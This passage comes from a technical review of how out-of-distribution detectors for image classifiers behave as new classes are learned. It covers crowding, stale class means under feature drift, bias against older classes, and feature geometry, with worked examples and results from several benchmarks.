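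where $\lambda_i$ sets the width of the boundary and $\kappa_i$ its sharpness. If a new class lands close to an old one, the old class's boundaries shrink. An unknown input that an old class used to accept may therefore be flagged after the update, which cannot happen with the nearest-non-outlier rule.

The extreme value machine's accuracy rose as classes were added, while the nearest-non-outlier rule was less accurate at every point and had a worse trend. *The Extreme Value Machine* attributes the rise to tight boundaries that reject unknown inputs well. The changing mix of known and unknown images may also have contributed. The two methods also used different distances. The extreme value machine used cosine similarity because it performed poorly with Euclidean distance, but the nearest-non-outlier rule rejected almost everything with cosine similarity.

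A system can sometimes add a class without refitting all its boundaries. In *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022) store the distance from each example to the farthest of the neighbours used to fit its boundary. They refit the boundary only when a new example from another class falls within that distance. The result is identical to refitting everything, provided that the system keeps all its examples. On handwritten digits, they refitted as few as 0.6% of the boundaries when adding five images at a time, but 99.5% when adding 250 at a time with boundaries fitted to 250 neighbours. A new class can thus affect a few old boundaries or nearly all of them, depending on how many neighbours are used to fit each one.

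### Learning new classes after deployment

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built a system that uses a Mahalanobis score to find new classes and then learns them. Its features come from DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on images without labels, which stays frozen throughout. The system works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it computes the mean of each initial class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all of them.
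2. When an image arrives, it computes the feature vector $z$ and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
3. It flags the image if this distance exceeds a threshold, or if the image is near the mean of an "emerging" class, which is a new class with fewer than 30 labelled examples so far.
4. A person labels the flagged image. If it belongs to an initial class, nothing changes. If it belongs to a new class that already has $n_i$ examples, the system updates that class's mean:
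$$\mu_i\leftarrow\frac{n_i\,\mu_i+z}{n_i+1}$$
5. After 30 updates, the new class counts as learned, and the system starts to accept images near its mean.

For example, if a new class has four examples and a mean of 2 along some direction, a fifth example at 7 moves the mean to 3. The covariance never changes. Another version of the system uses a relative Mahalanobis score, and its background Gaussian also comes from the initial classes only.

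A mean of 30 examples is still noisy. DINOv2's feature vectors have 768 entries, so if the features were Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared distance of new examples from the estimated mean would be $768\times(1+1/30)\approx794$ instead of 768. This increase is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the squared distances, which is about 40, so a threshold that flags 5% of examples around an exact mean would flag about 16% around this one. Noisy means therefore make recently learned classes look less familiar, which pushes the error rate in the opposite direction to crowding.

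The labelled examples are also a biased sample. If a new class lies close to an old one, the system accepts some of its images as members of the old class and does not request labels for them. It computes the new mean only from the images it flagged, which tend to be farther from the old classes, so the estimated mean is too far from those classes.

### Detection while the class list doubles

Kaymak and colleagues used half the classes of each dataset as initial classes and introduced the other half after deployment. The incoming images included 50 from every class, old or new. The images arrived in random order in one experiment, while in the other the new classes came in five groups, each finishing before the next began.

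The F-score measures detection as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown images that are flagged). The table gives the F-scores for the plain Mahalanobis score, with and without the means of emerging classes.

| Dataset | Known classes, start to end | Without emerging means: random order | Without: five groups | With emerging means: random order | With: five groups |
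|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 to 10 | 75.2% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 to 100 | 73.9% | 72.8% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 100 to 200 | 76.9% | 75.9% | 78.3% | 77.6% |

Each number in the table covers a whole run, so the table doesn't show how detection changed as classes were added. Even a breakdown over time would show little for the runs in random order. A new class needs 30 of its 50 images before it counts as learned, so on average at least 60% of the run has passed by then. The system therefore knows only the initial classes for most of the run, and few unknown images remain once new classes are added.

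The five groups provide a better test. On CIFAR-100, the system starts with 50 classes. If it learns all ten classes in each group, it knows 90 when the last group arrives, and an average of 70 across the five arrivals. Unknown images are therefore compared with more known classes than in the random-order test. Without the emerging means, the F-score was 1.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 lower on TinyImageNet, which is more than the variation between repeated runs. The 0.4-point difference on CIFAR-10 is within that variation.

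This result is consistent with mild crowding, but it could have other causes. An F-score also falls if the system flags more known images, and Kaymak and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately for the two orders. The relative score gave a slightly higher F-score in the five-group experiment on CIFAR-10 and lower ones on the other two datasets.

Using emerging means helped most on CIFAR-100, where it raised the F-score by more than 5 points in both orders. Adding a mean normally makes the detector more likely to accept nearby images as known. Here, for a class's first 30 examples, the system treats closeness to the new mean as a sign that an image is unknown, so adding the mean improves detection. Kaymak and colleagues also report higher F-scores when classes need more than 30 examples to count as learned, but the system then asks the person labeling the images more questions.

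The absolute F-scores are less impressive than they look. Flagging every image as unknown would give an F-score of 67% if all images of new classes counted as unknown, or 46% if they stopped counting after the first 30. Kaymak and colleagues also chose the thresholds so that precision and recall on the unknown images were similar. This requires knowing which images are unknown, information a deployed system would not have in advance.

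Final classification accuracy was only slightly lower when means were added one example at a time, even though detection along the way was mediocre. On CIFAR-100, the version with the relative score ended with an accuracy of 85.3%, against 85.7% for the same kind of classifier fitted to all 100 classes at once.

*The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) measures detection at one point as classes are added to a pre-trained model, which learns each group of classes through a small add-on. The relative Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 88.7% on CIFAR-100, with 80 classes known and 20 unknown. Its AUROC was 76.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, with 160 classes known and 40 unknown. On ImageNet-R, the kNN score was close to chance, at 53.5%, and every detector tested had an FPR95 of roughly 80% or more. Detection was worse with the larger class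 list, but the ImageNet-R images are also much harder, and the effects of class count and image difficulty can't be separated with only one class count per dataset.

### Keeping the old covariance

Keeping $\Sigma$ fixed assumes that new classes have the same shape as the old ones. When they don't, the detector rejects some inputs from the new class and accepts some out-of-distribution inputs around the new class mean.

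Suppose three old classes each have a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and a new class has a variance of 0.25 horizontally and 4 vertically. The detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance using the old classes' variances and flags any input that scores above 6.0. A typical member of the new class, 2 units above its mean, scores $2^2/0.25=16$ and is flagged. The detector flags about 54% of the new class. It also accepts an unknown input 4 units to the right of the new mean, which scores $4^2/4=4$, although that input is eight of the new class's standard deviations away.

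Refitting the shared covariance to all four classes lets typical members of the new class pass, but it worsens detection around the old classes, even though the new mean may be nowhere near them. If the classes are equally large, the vertical variance rises from 0.25 to about 1.19, and a typical member of the new class scores 3.4. An unknown input 2 units above the mean of an old class, which used to score 16, now also scores 3.4 and passes. The threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs also rises, to about 7.4. Researchers who refit the covariance at every step could easily mistake this effect for crowding around the means.

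The remaining option is to give each new class its own covariance. When Kaymak and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, classification accuracy dropped from 85.3% to 82.9%. They suspect that the new classes had too few examples, which is plausible with at most 50 per class and 768 features. They did not report the effect on detection or try refitting the shared covariance, so their result is better evidence for sharing a covariance than for never updating it.

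Old and new classes may not have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that the lengths of real feature vectors varied much more, both within and between classes, than a Gaussian model with a shared covariance would predict. A covariance estimated from a few initial classes could therefore fit later ones badly, especially if the initial classes are all of one kind.

### Features the network never learned

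A frozen network can only separate inputs that its features already distinguish. Suppose a network trained on vehicles gives dogs and wolves the same distribution of feature vectors, far from every vehicle, so the detector flags both as out-of-distribution. Once an engineer adds a dog class, a threshold that accepts 95% of dogs also accepts 95% of wolves, and the two rates stay equal under any choice of covariance or threshold. Training the network jointly on dogs and vehicles might produce features that separate dogs from wolves. If it does, an experiment that freezes the network overstates the harm of adding a class.

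*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) similarly argues that, in classification, a frozen extractor's initial training limits how varied and robust the features for new classes can be. Bendale and Boult's results agree with this, since their system did better when it learned its distance matrix $W$ from 200 initial classes than from 50.

Kaymak and colleagues are more optimistic and expect stronger pre-trained networks to make learning new features unnecessary. They compared three networks using the relative score. The average F-score was 66% for a small transformer trained on 611 ImageNet classes, 71% for an older self-supervised transformer and 79% for DINOv2. The choice of network affected the F-score far more than the order in which classes arrived, since the two orders differed by only about one point.

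The small transformer's training data overlapped least with the test classes, because its developers had removed the 389 ImageNet classes that resembled classes in the test datasets. DINOv2 learned without labels, but its training images may well have shown the same kinds of object as the test images. The AlexNet experiment has a similar problem if it used the standard version of that network, which was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including those the test treated as unknown. A network that has already learned to separate the unknown classes puts more distance between them and the known ones, so these experiments may understate how much crowding would occur with objects that are new to both the network and the detector.

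## Experiments that train on classes in sequence

Networks that learn classes in sequence are worse at detecting unknown inputs than networks trained on the same classes together, but crowding is probably not the main reason. On CIFAR-100, a network that could train on all the data so far had an AUROC of about 74% with the softmax score, whether the classes arrived in 5, 10 or 20 groups. A network that kept only a small sample of old images reached 67% with 5 groups and 64% with 20, although the average number of known classes was the same. Distance detectors have a further problem because their stored class means stop matching the network.

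### Why stored means and covariances go stale

In class-incremental learning, classes arrive in groups called tasks. The network has to tell apart all the classes it has seen without knowing which task an input comes from, and most of the old training data are gone. If it simply trains on the new task, the weights it used for the old classes change, and accuracy on those classes collapses, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) measured this on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. A method that only penalises changes to important weights ended with 9% accuracy over all 100 classes, against about 70% for a jointly trained network. A network that recognised little besides the last ten classes would get a similar score.

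Better methods keep a small memory of old images and replay them alongside the new ones, minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}}$ are the classification losses on new and stored images, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Others use distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs. Both approaches reduce forgetting, but they still let the features of old classes move.

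This movement is feature drift. Let $h_s$ be the network just after it learned class $c$, and $h_t$ the network some tasks later. The detector stores the mean of $h_s(x)$ over the class's training images, but it compares that mean with features computed by $h_t$. If the mean has moved by $\Delta_c$ and the spread has stayed the same, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the class's own examples from the stored mean rises from $d$ to

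$$d+\Delta_c^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_c$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. Drift can do this without any forgetting. If all features rotate together and the final layer rotates with them, the network's accuracy stays the same, but every stored mean is wrong.

The Mahalanobis score is especially sensitive to drift because it magnifies small shifts along directions where known inputs hardly vary. Suppose a class's features have 512 dimensions, with a variance of 1 along 112 of them and 0.01 along the other 400, and training on a new task shifts the whole class by 0.1 along each of those 400. The average squared Euclidean distance to the old mean rises only from 116 to 120, and a threshold that used to flag 5% of the class now flags about 8%. The average Mahalanobis score rises from 512 to 912, far above the threshold of about 566 that used to flag 5% of the class, so the detector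 now flags nearly the whole class. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis score gets much of its detection power from the same low-variance directions.

The shared covariance also becomes outdated as the network changes. If a developer adds each new class's spread to a running average, the result mixes measurements from several versions of the network and may not accurately describe any of them. Recomputing these statistics requires images of the old classes. A memory of 2,000 images provides only 20 for each of 100 classes, enough for a rough mean but far too few for a separate covariance per class.

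### A sketch with two classes

Suppose a network with two feature dimensions learns class A and then class B, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions. After the network learns A, the detector stores A's mean at (0, 0) and accepts examples within a squared distance of 6.0, which covers 95% of A. Training on B puts B's examples around (10, 0), but it also shifts the centre of A's examples to (0, 3). Their average squared distance from A's stored mean rises from 2 to 11, and the detector flags 77% of A instead of 5%.

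Unlike crowding, which makes a detector accept unknown inputs, drift makes it flag known ones. The stale mean also makes the detector accept anything near (0, 0), where no known class has examples any more.

Recalibrating the threshold makes the two errors hard to tell apart. If half the known inputs come from A and half from B, the threshold must rise from 6.0 to about 19.5 for 95% of them to pass. The detector then accepts everything within 4.4 units of either stored mean instead of 2.4, which more than triples the accepted area. FPR95 always uses a threshold recalibrated this way, so it rises under drift as well as crowding. A researcher could find out which is responsible by recomputing A's mean from the original images and testing the detector again. If performance returns to its earlier level, the stale mean was the cause.

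### Fifteen learning methods and fourteen detectors

Gupta, Balia and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of learning methods and detectors. They split CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks of equal size and trained a ResNet-32, a small image network, with each of 15 learning methods. Nine of these methods use a memory, five restrict how the weights or outputs may change, and one adds new parts to the network for each task. They combined each method with 14 detectors that work on an already trained network, and repeated every run with three orders of the classes. After each task, they treated the classes learned so far as known and all later classes as unknown.

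With almost every learning method, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than simple scores based on the classifier's outputs. The most reliable detectors were the highest softmax probability, the highest raw output, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor results of more complex detectors to their sensitivity to changing features.

The way the benchmark updates the Mahalanobis score makes this explanation plausible. After each task, it computes the means of the new classes and updates the covariance, but it does not recompute the statistics of old classes. The procedure comes from Lee and colleagues, who designed it for a frozen network. When the network keeps training, the old means still come from earlier versions of it. The benchmark therefore tests the Mahalanobis score with stale statistics, and the score might do better with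 old means recomputed from stored images. The benchmark's 14 detectors do not include kNN.

The one exception was iCaRL, a learning method that assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. With iCaRL, the Mahalanobis score did best, and it beat its own result on the jointly trained network by 12%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning methods built around class means may suit distance detectors. iCaRL also uses distillation, which should slow the drift.

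But the comparison with joint training may make iCaRL look better than it is. The joint baseline continues training the same network on all the data so far, rather than starting a new one at each step, so its features change too. If Gupta and colleagues also kept that network's old means, the Mahalanobis score used outdated means for both networks, and iCaRL's features may simply have drifted less. With the softmax score, which uses no stored means, iCaRL did much worse than joint training (63% against 74% with ten tasks).

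PixMix, a training method that blends training images with pictures of fractals, also helped, raising the Mahalanobis score's results by 5% to 10% compared with ordinary sequential training. It raised the softmax AUROC of the jointly trained network by about 2 points too, so at least some of its benefit doesn't depend on learning in sequence. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a separate collection of 300,000 images, was less consistent. With five tasks, it raised plain replay's softmax AUROC from 67% to 74%, matching joint training without outlier exposure, but lowered iCaRL's from 68% to 58%.

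### Joint training as a control

The softmax results are a useful control because Gupta and colleagues also measured them on the jointly trained network. The table gives the AUROC without PixMix, outlier exposure or any other change to training. Each figure is an average of the measurements taken as classes were added.

| Learning method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all data so far | 74% | 74% | 74% |
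| Plain replay | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| ER-ACE (replay with a modified loss) | 68% | 66% | 64% |
| BiC (replay with corrected outputs) | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| iCaRL (replay, distillation and class means) | 68% | 63% | 56% |
| LwF (distillation without a memory) | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| DynamicER (a growing network) | 64% | 58% | 54% |

The measurements average 50 known classes in every split, so the number of known classes does not explain the declines from left to right in the table. With five tasks, the measurements come at 20, 40, 60 and 80 known classes. With ten tasks they run from 10 to 90, and with twenty from 5 to 95. There is no measurement at 100 because no unknown classes remain. The splits differ in how many times the network has to learn new classes without most of its old data. As that number rises, every sequential method in the table gets worse, while joint training is unaffected.

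Plain replay therefore loses about 7 points from sequential training with five tasks and more than 10 with twenty. Several effects contribute to these losses. The replay network trains on far fewer old images than the joint network: when 90 classes are known in the ten-task split, the joint network has 45,000 images, while the replay network has 5,000 new images and 2,000 stored ones. The replay network's classifier can also be biased towards the new classes, its features can drift, and it classifies images of known classes much less accurately. The control does not show how much each effect contributes.

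The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of crowding. Its results are averaged over steps with different numbers of classes, so a constant 74% does not mean that the joint network detected unknown images equally well with 10 and with 90 classes. The comparison also doesn't measure how much stale means hurt a distance detector, because the softmax score does not use them.

DynamicER's results show that preserving old features is not enough to make a confidence score useful for out-of-distribution detection. The method adds feature extractors for new tasks without altering the old representations, and its classification accuracy was among the best in the benchmark. But with twenty tasks, its softmax score detected out-of-distribution inputs only about as well as guessing. With ten tasks, LwF was far less accurate than DynamicER (46% against 60%, averaged over the run) but slightly better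 at detection.

### Unknown classes that run out

When future classes serve as the unknowns, the set of unknown classes changes at every step, which is a problem for every step-by-step result of this kind. In the ten-task split, the first measurement has 10 known and 90 unknown classes, and the last has 90 known and 10 unknown. AUROC does not depend on the number of unknown images, but it does depend on what they show.

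As the network learns more classes, the remaining unknown classes also tend to resemble the known ones more. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories of five classes each, such as five kinds of fish. If the classes arrive in random order, an unknown class has a 35% chance of sharing its category with at least one of the first 10 classes. With 50 known classes the chance is 94%, and with 90 it is almost 100%. As with joint training, this resemblance alone could make detection harder.

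The last measurements are also the noisiest because few unknown classes remain. With twenty tasks, the final measurement uses only five, so a few distinctive classes could raise the result considerably. Averaging over three class orders reduces this noise but does not remove it.

An experiment could avoid this by setting aside, say, 20 classes that the network never learns and using them as the unknowns throughout. The unknown images would then stay the same, although the known classes would still resemble them more as the network learned more classes.

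### Few large steps or many small ones

In *OpenCIL*, an earlier benchmark, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) took the unknown images from other datasets. They tested four learning methods with 15 detectors on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-100, the unknown images came from two object datasets similar to it and from four dissimilar datasets, such as digits and textures. They increased the number of unknown test images in proportion to the known ones, so the ratio stayed fixed and the unknown datasets never ran out.

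They did not test the Mahalanobis or plain kNN scores. The closest detectors they tested are NNGuide, the nearest-neighbour variant of the energy score, and Relation, which compares an input with training examples in feature space. Both used only images from the current task and the images stored from earlier tasks. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four learning methods, all six unknown datasets and all steps.

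| Known data | Steps | NNGuide | Relation | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 steps of 5 classes | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 steps of 10 | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 steps of 20 | 74% | 70% | 71% |
| ImageNet-1K | 20 steps of 50 | 66% | 64% | 63% |
| ImageNet-1K | 10 steps of 100 | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| ImageNet-1K | 5 steps of 200 | 74% | 73% | 70% |

Detection was better with larger steps, most clearly on ImageNet. Larger steps also meant more known classes on average, because the network started with more of them. On ImageNet, the average is 525 with 20 steps and 600 with 5. If the number of classes were the main influence, larger steps should have made detection worse. Repeated updates probably matter more, although starting with 200 classes instead of 50 may also give the network better features.

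The distance-based scores helped mainly with dissimilar unknowns. In the runs that added five CIFAR-100 classes at a time, NNGuide averaged 73% on the dissimilar datasets and 68% on the similar ones, while softmax averaged 69% on both. Distance-based scores therefore seem to keep their usual advantage on dissimilar unknowns after sequential training, at least when the detector recomputes the features of its stored images with the current network.

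Storing images instead of means avoids stale statistics but leaves far fewer examples of old classes than of new ones. When CIFAR-100 is learned ten classes at a time, each new class at the last step has 500 images, while each old class has about 22. A kNN detector with $k=50$ could find all 50 neighbours of a new-class image within its own class. Some neighbours of an old-class image would have to come from other classes, so the image would seem more out-of-distribution than it should.

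Miao and colleagues also followed four detectors step by step on CIFAR-100. The detectors' AUROC fell quickly during the first steps and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling. Miao and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because once the network has largely forgotten some classes, telling them apart from unknown inputs cannot get much harder. Crowding could produce a similar curve. In the earlier formula for random class means, going from 10 to 20 classes brings the nearest mean closer by roughly eight times as much as going from 90 to 100. The shape of the curve therefore does not show whether forgetting or crowding caused it.

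### Bias against older classes

Miao and colleagues found that the networks became less confident about images from old classes than about images from new ones, and were overconfident about unknown images, particularly those they assigned to new classes. The networks could therefore be less confident about an image from an old class than about an unknown image. Both biases grew with the number of steps.

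At each step, most of the training images belong to new classes, so the final layer learns to give those classes high outputs, even for unknown images. This bias does not depend on distances to class means, so a confidence-based detector can get worse with each added task even if the features do not become more crowded.

To reduce the biases, Miao and colleagues freeze the network's features and train an extra classifier for detection. They blend images from two different new classes and train the classifier to treat the blends as unknown, which makes it less likely to assign unfamiliar images to new classes. They also blend stored old images with new ones to make the examples of the old classes more varied. In the runs with ten tasks, this raised the AUROC of the energy score with iCaRL from 70% to 74% on CIFAR-100 and from 66% to 69% on ImageNet. Because the features did not change, the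 extra classifier alone must have repaired this part of the damage from sequential training.

A later experiment isolates this bias more clearly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) used a pre-trained vision transformer with frozen weights. For each task, they trained a classifier and a set of prompts, which are small vectors that steer the frozen transformer. They split ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet objects) into five tasks, trained on the first four, and used the fifth as the unknown data. They measured detection separately for each of the first four tasks, and the FPR95 was considerably higher for older tasks than for recent ones.

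In this comparison, every task has the same network, total number of known classes and unknown images, so crowding from a longer class list cannot explain why older tasks do worse. The transformer's own weights did not change either, so the bias against older tasks must come mostly from the parts that kept training, unless those tasks happened to contain harder classes.

The classifier in this test was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of its activation functions instead of using fixed ones. It passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped functions, so training on one range of values has little effect on distant ranges. This reduces forgetting, but it did not prevent the bias against older tasks.

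Udayangani and colleagues responded by making the bells narrower for older tasks, so that the classifier distinguishes more sharply between old classes and similar unknown images. Task $t$ of $N$ gets the relative width

$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{\min}+\frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})$$

For example, five tasks with widths ranging from 0.5 to 1 get widths of 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. At test time, the system uses the width of the task whose learned key vector is most similar to the input. Another version multiplies the softmax confidence by that similarity, so an input has to resemble both a known task and a known class to score highly.

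On CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the remedy lowered the FPR95 from 60% to 52% with five tasks, and adding the similarity lowered it further to 49%. With ten tasks, the full method lowered it only from 71% to 68%. On ImageNet-R with five tasks, the full method lowered it from 43% to 40%.

Giving older tasks narrower bells produced only part of the gain. The original classifier had an average FPR95 of 63% over the three CUB-200 splits. Making all the bells equally narrow lowered it to 60%, and adapting their width to the age of the task lowered it to 58%. The equally narrow bells reduced classification accuracy by about 2 points, while the adaptive ones barely changed it. Adding the similarity to the original classifier, with its bells unchanged, also lowered the FPR95 to 58%. The features compared with the stored keys come from the frozen transformer, so later training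 does not move them away from the keys.

On CUB-200 with five tasks, a classifier that compared images with class means labelled known birds more accurately than an ordinary linear classifier (81% against 74%). But it was worse at detecting unknown species, with an FPR95 of 77% against 66%. Class means that separate known species well may therefore not be enough to detect unknown ones.

### Why class-incremental learning needs detection

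Kim and colleagues argued that a system can learn classes incrementally only if it can also detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) builds on this argument.

1. Each class belongs to exactly one task. To recognise class $j$ of task $t$, a system has to identify the task and then the class within it, so the probability is a product:
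$$P(j,t\mid x)=P(t\mid x)\,P(j\mid x,t)$$
2. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum. Neither term can be negative, so the total loss is small only if both terms are small. A system that picks the right task with a probability of 80%, and then the right class with 90%, has a probability of only 72% of being right overall.
3. If the system identifies tasks well, it gives inputs from other tasks a low $P(t\mid x)$. This probability can therefore serve as an out-of-distribution detector for task $t$, with the other tasks as its unknowns.
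4. In the other direction, if every task has a good detector, the system can identify the task by choosing the detector that finds the input most familiar.

Good class-incremental learning therefore requires good out-of-distribution detection between tasks, and such detection is enough if the system can also distinguish the classes within each task.

The last premise is harder to satisfy when there are more tasks. Suppose the right task's detector gives an input a familiarity of 0.99 and every other detector gives it 0.01. After scaling these values to add up to one, the right task has a probability of 92% with 10 tasks but only 50% with 100. The small values from the other detectors add up, as small chances of acceptance do in crowding.

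The argument concerns inputs from other known tasks, which are unknown to one detector but not to the whole system. It does not guarantee that the system will recognise something new, since a system could assign every known image to the right task and still accept every new object. The probabilities $P(t\mid x)$ add up to one over the known tasks, so if there are few tasks, even a photograph that belongs to none of them must get a high probability for at least one.

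A learning method that classifies more accurately can be worse at detecting truly unknown inputs. In Miao and colleagues' benchmark, when ImageNet classes were added 100 at a time, the learning method WA was more accurate than BiC (52% against 50%) but had a lower average AUROC for detection (67% against 69%). In the Cagliari benchmark, the best learning method and the best detector also did not always make the best combination.

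### Protecting the old features

A network can avoid feature drift by blocking changes to the weights that old tasks rely on. Hard attention masking, the method in this group that matters most for the Mahalanobis score, learns a mask for each task that says which units the task uses. For unit $i$, the mask value is

$$a_i=\sigma(s\,e_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $e_i$ is a learned number and $s$ makes the transition steep. With $s=100$, for instance, $e_i=0.1$ gives a mask value of about 0.99995 and $e_i=-0.1$ gives about 0.00005, so each unit is practically on or off. When the network learns later tasks, the method blocks updates to the units that earlier tasks use.

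Applying an old task's mask then reproduces the features the network computed when it learned that task. In the two-class sketch, A's examples would stay centred on (0, 0) under A's mask after the network learned B, so the stored mean and covariance would remain valid. The detector would flag 5% of A's examples instead of 77%. Gupta, Balia and colleagues highlight this combination as a way to make the Mahalanobis score work in sequential training.

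Kim and colleagues used masking in a system called MORE. It adds small trainable modules to a frozen, pre-trained transformer and gives each task its own mask and its own classifier, called a head. To choose a head, it multiplies each head's softmax probabilities by a factor based on the Mahalanobis distance and compares the results. MORE also stores old images and trains each head to classify images from other tasks as unknown, updating the old heads after every new task.

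Gupta, Angioni and colleagues tested whether the stored images are necessary. Their system, BUILD, keeps the masks and separate heads but trains each head only on its own task, without stored images. At test time, it passes the input through every head and uses a detection score, such as Mahalanobis or energy, to find the head whose training data the input most resembles. If the input doesn't resemble any head's training data, the system can reject it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they report accuracy comparable to MORE's and better rejection of unknown inputs. They also found BUILD more stable across different scores.

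BUILD makes it easier to separate drift from crowding. If masking works perfectly, an old head gives an input the same score after every later task, as in a frozen network. If an unknown input is rejected before a new task but accepted after it, the cause must then be the new head or a changed threshold. Crowding can still occur, because each new head gives an unknown input another chance to be accepted as known, just as each new class mean does in a frozen network.

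The scores of different heads also have to be comparable. Each head measures distances in its own feature space, so a distance of 500 may be ordinary for one head and extreme for another. If one head gives small distances to almost everything, the system will assign it inputs that belong to other tasks, as well as unknown inputs. Masking also requires the system to compute a separate set of features for every task, and each task leaves fewer units that later tasks can change.

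In Udayangani and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-R, MORE's AUROC hardly changed with the number of tasks, at 81% with 5 tasks and 79% with 40. The AUROC of an ordinary linear classifier with the softmax score fell from 85% to 82% but stayed higher than MORE's. MORE's FPR95 rose from 46% to 60%. They tested a version of MORE built on their own prompt-based system, so these figures may not reflect how well masking works in the original. The test conditions also differed with the number of tasks, because the last measurement had 160 known and 40 unknown classes with 5 tasks, but 195 known and 5 unknown with 40.

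## Studies that measure or alter the feature geometry

Changing a network's feature geometry can greatly improve distance-based detection, but the improvement does not grow steadily with the number of classes, as it should if crowding caused most failures. Scaling every feature vector to the same length helps most. On the ResNet-18 networks that Kim and Yoon (2026) tested in *MahaVar*, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 21 points lower with 100 known classes than with 10. Scaling reduced this gap to 8 points without changing the number of class means.

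If crowding causes detection failures, networks with well-separated classes should detect unknown inputs better, and moving classes apart or making them more compact should affect detection. Researchers have tested both predictions, but usually without changing the number of classes, so even clear support for them does not show that crowding was the cause.

### Which feature spaces suit the Mahalanobis score

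Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared pre-trained vision transformers that differed in size, training data and whether they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. The paper revises a 2025 preprint, *Dissecting Mahalanobis*. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were the known data for every network, and the unknown images came from five other datasets. Because the number of classes never changed, the study shows which feature spaces suit the Mahalanobis score but doesn't test how adding classes affects it.

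Janiak and colleagues first measured how well each direction in feature space separates known from unknown inputs. For direction $i$, along which the features vary around their class means with variance $\lambda_i$, the separation is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[a_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[a_i]}{\lambda_i}$$

where $a_i$ is an input's squared displacement from its nearest class mean along that direction. A positive value means that unknown inputs are on average farther out than known ones.

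Greater separation did not always mean better detection. A BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had greater separation along many directions than a version fine-tuned on the much larger ImageNet-21K, yet its FPR95 was about the same or worse.

Average separation can be misleading because detection also depends on how much the scores overlap. Suppose known inputs have an average score of 100 and unknown inputs an average of 130. If both groups have a standard deviation of 5, a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs accepts almost no unknown ones. If both have a standard deviation of 30, such a threshold accepts about 74% of unknown inputs.

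Two other properties predicted detection better when combined. One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of directions in which features vary within a small neighbourhood. Janiak and colleagues estimated it from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ between an input and its $k=50$ nearest neighbours, and averaged the result over the dataset:

$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

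The formula uses how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat surface and about eight times as many in a three-dimensional region.

The other property is how unevenly the within-class variance is spread across directions. Janiak and colleagues sorted the variances from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line with slope $s$ to their logarithms, $\ln\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i$. With 768 directions, a slope of −0.01 makes the largest variance about 2,100 times the smallest, and a slope of −0.02 makes it about 4.6 million times the smallest. The Mahalanobis score divides by these variances, so a steep slope gives the directions of least variance much more weight than the others.

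A lower product $m\,|s|$ was strongly correlated with better detection by the plain score, the relative score and the distance to the background Gaussian alone. Neither property was sufficient on its own. Classification accuracy was also a poor guide to detection, since networks whose accuracy differed by more than 10 points could detect unknown images about equally well.

This product does not measure crowding, though. Doubling the distances between class means without changing the spread around them would leave the variances and their slope the same. It would also barely change the local dimension, provided that most of an input's 50 nearest neighbours belong to its own class. The product would therefore predict no improvement, but in the earlier Gaussian example, merely doubling the squared distances between classes sharply reduced the share of accepted unknown inputs.

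Making every class more compact by the same factor would also leave the slope unchanged. The product's success therefore suggests that differences between these networks depend more on the shape of their classes than on the distances between classes, unless networks with favourable shapes also tend to space their classes better. Janiak and colleagues did find correlations with the spread between class means, but mainly for the distance to the background Gaussian, which does not compare an input with individual classes.

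### Scaling features to the same length

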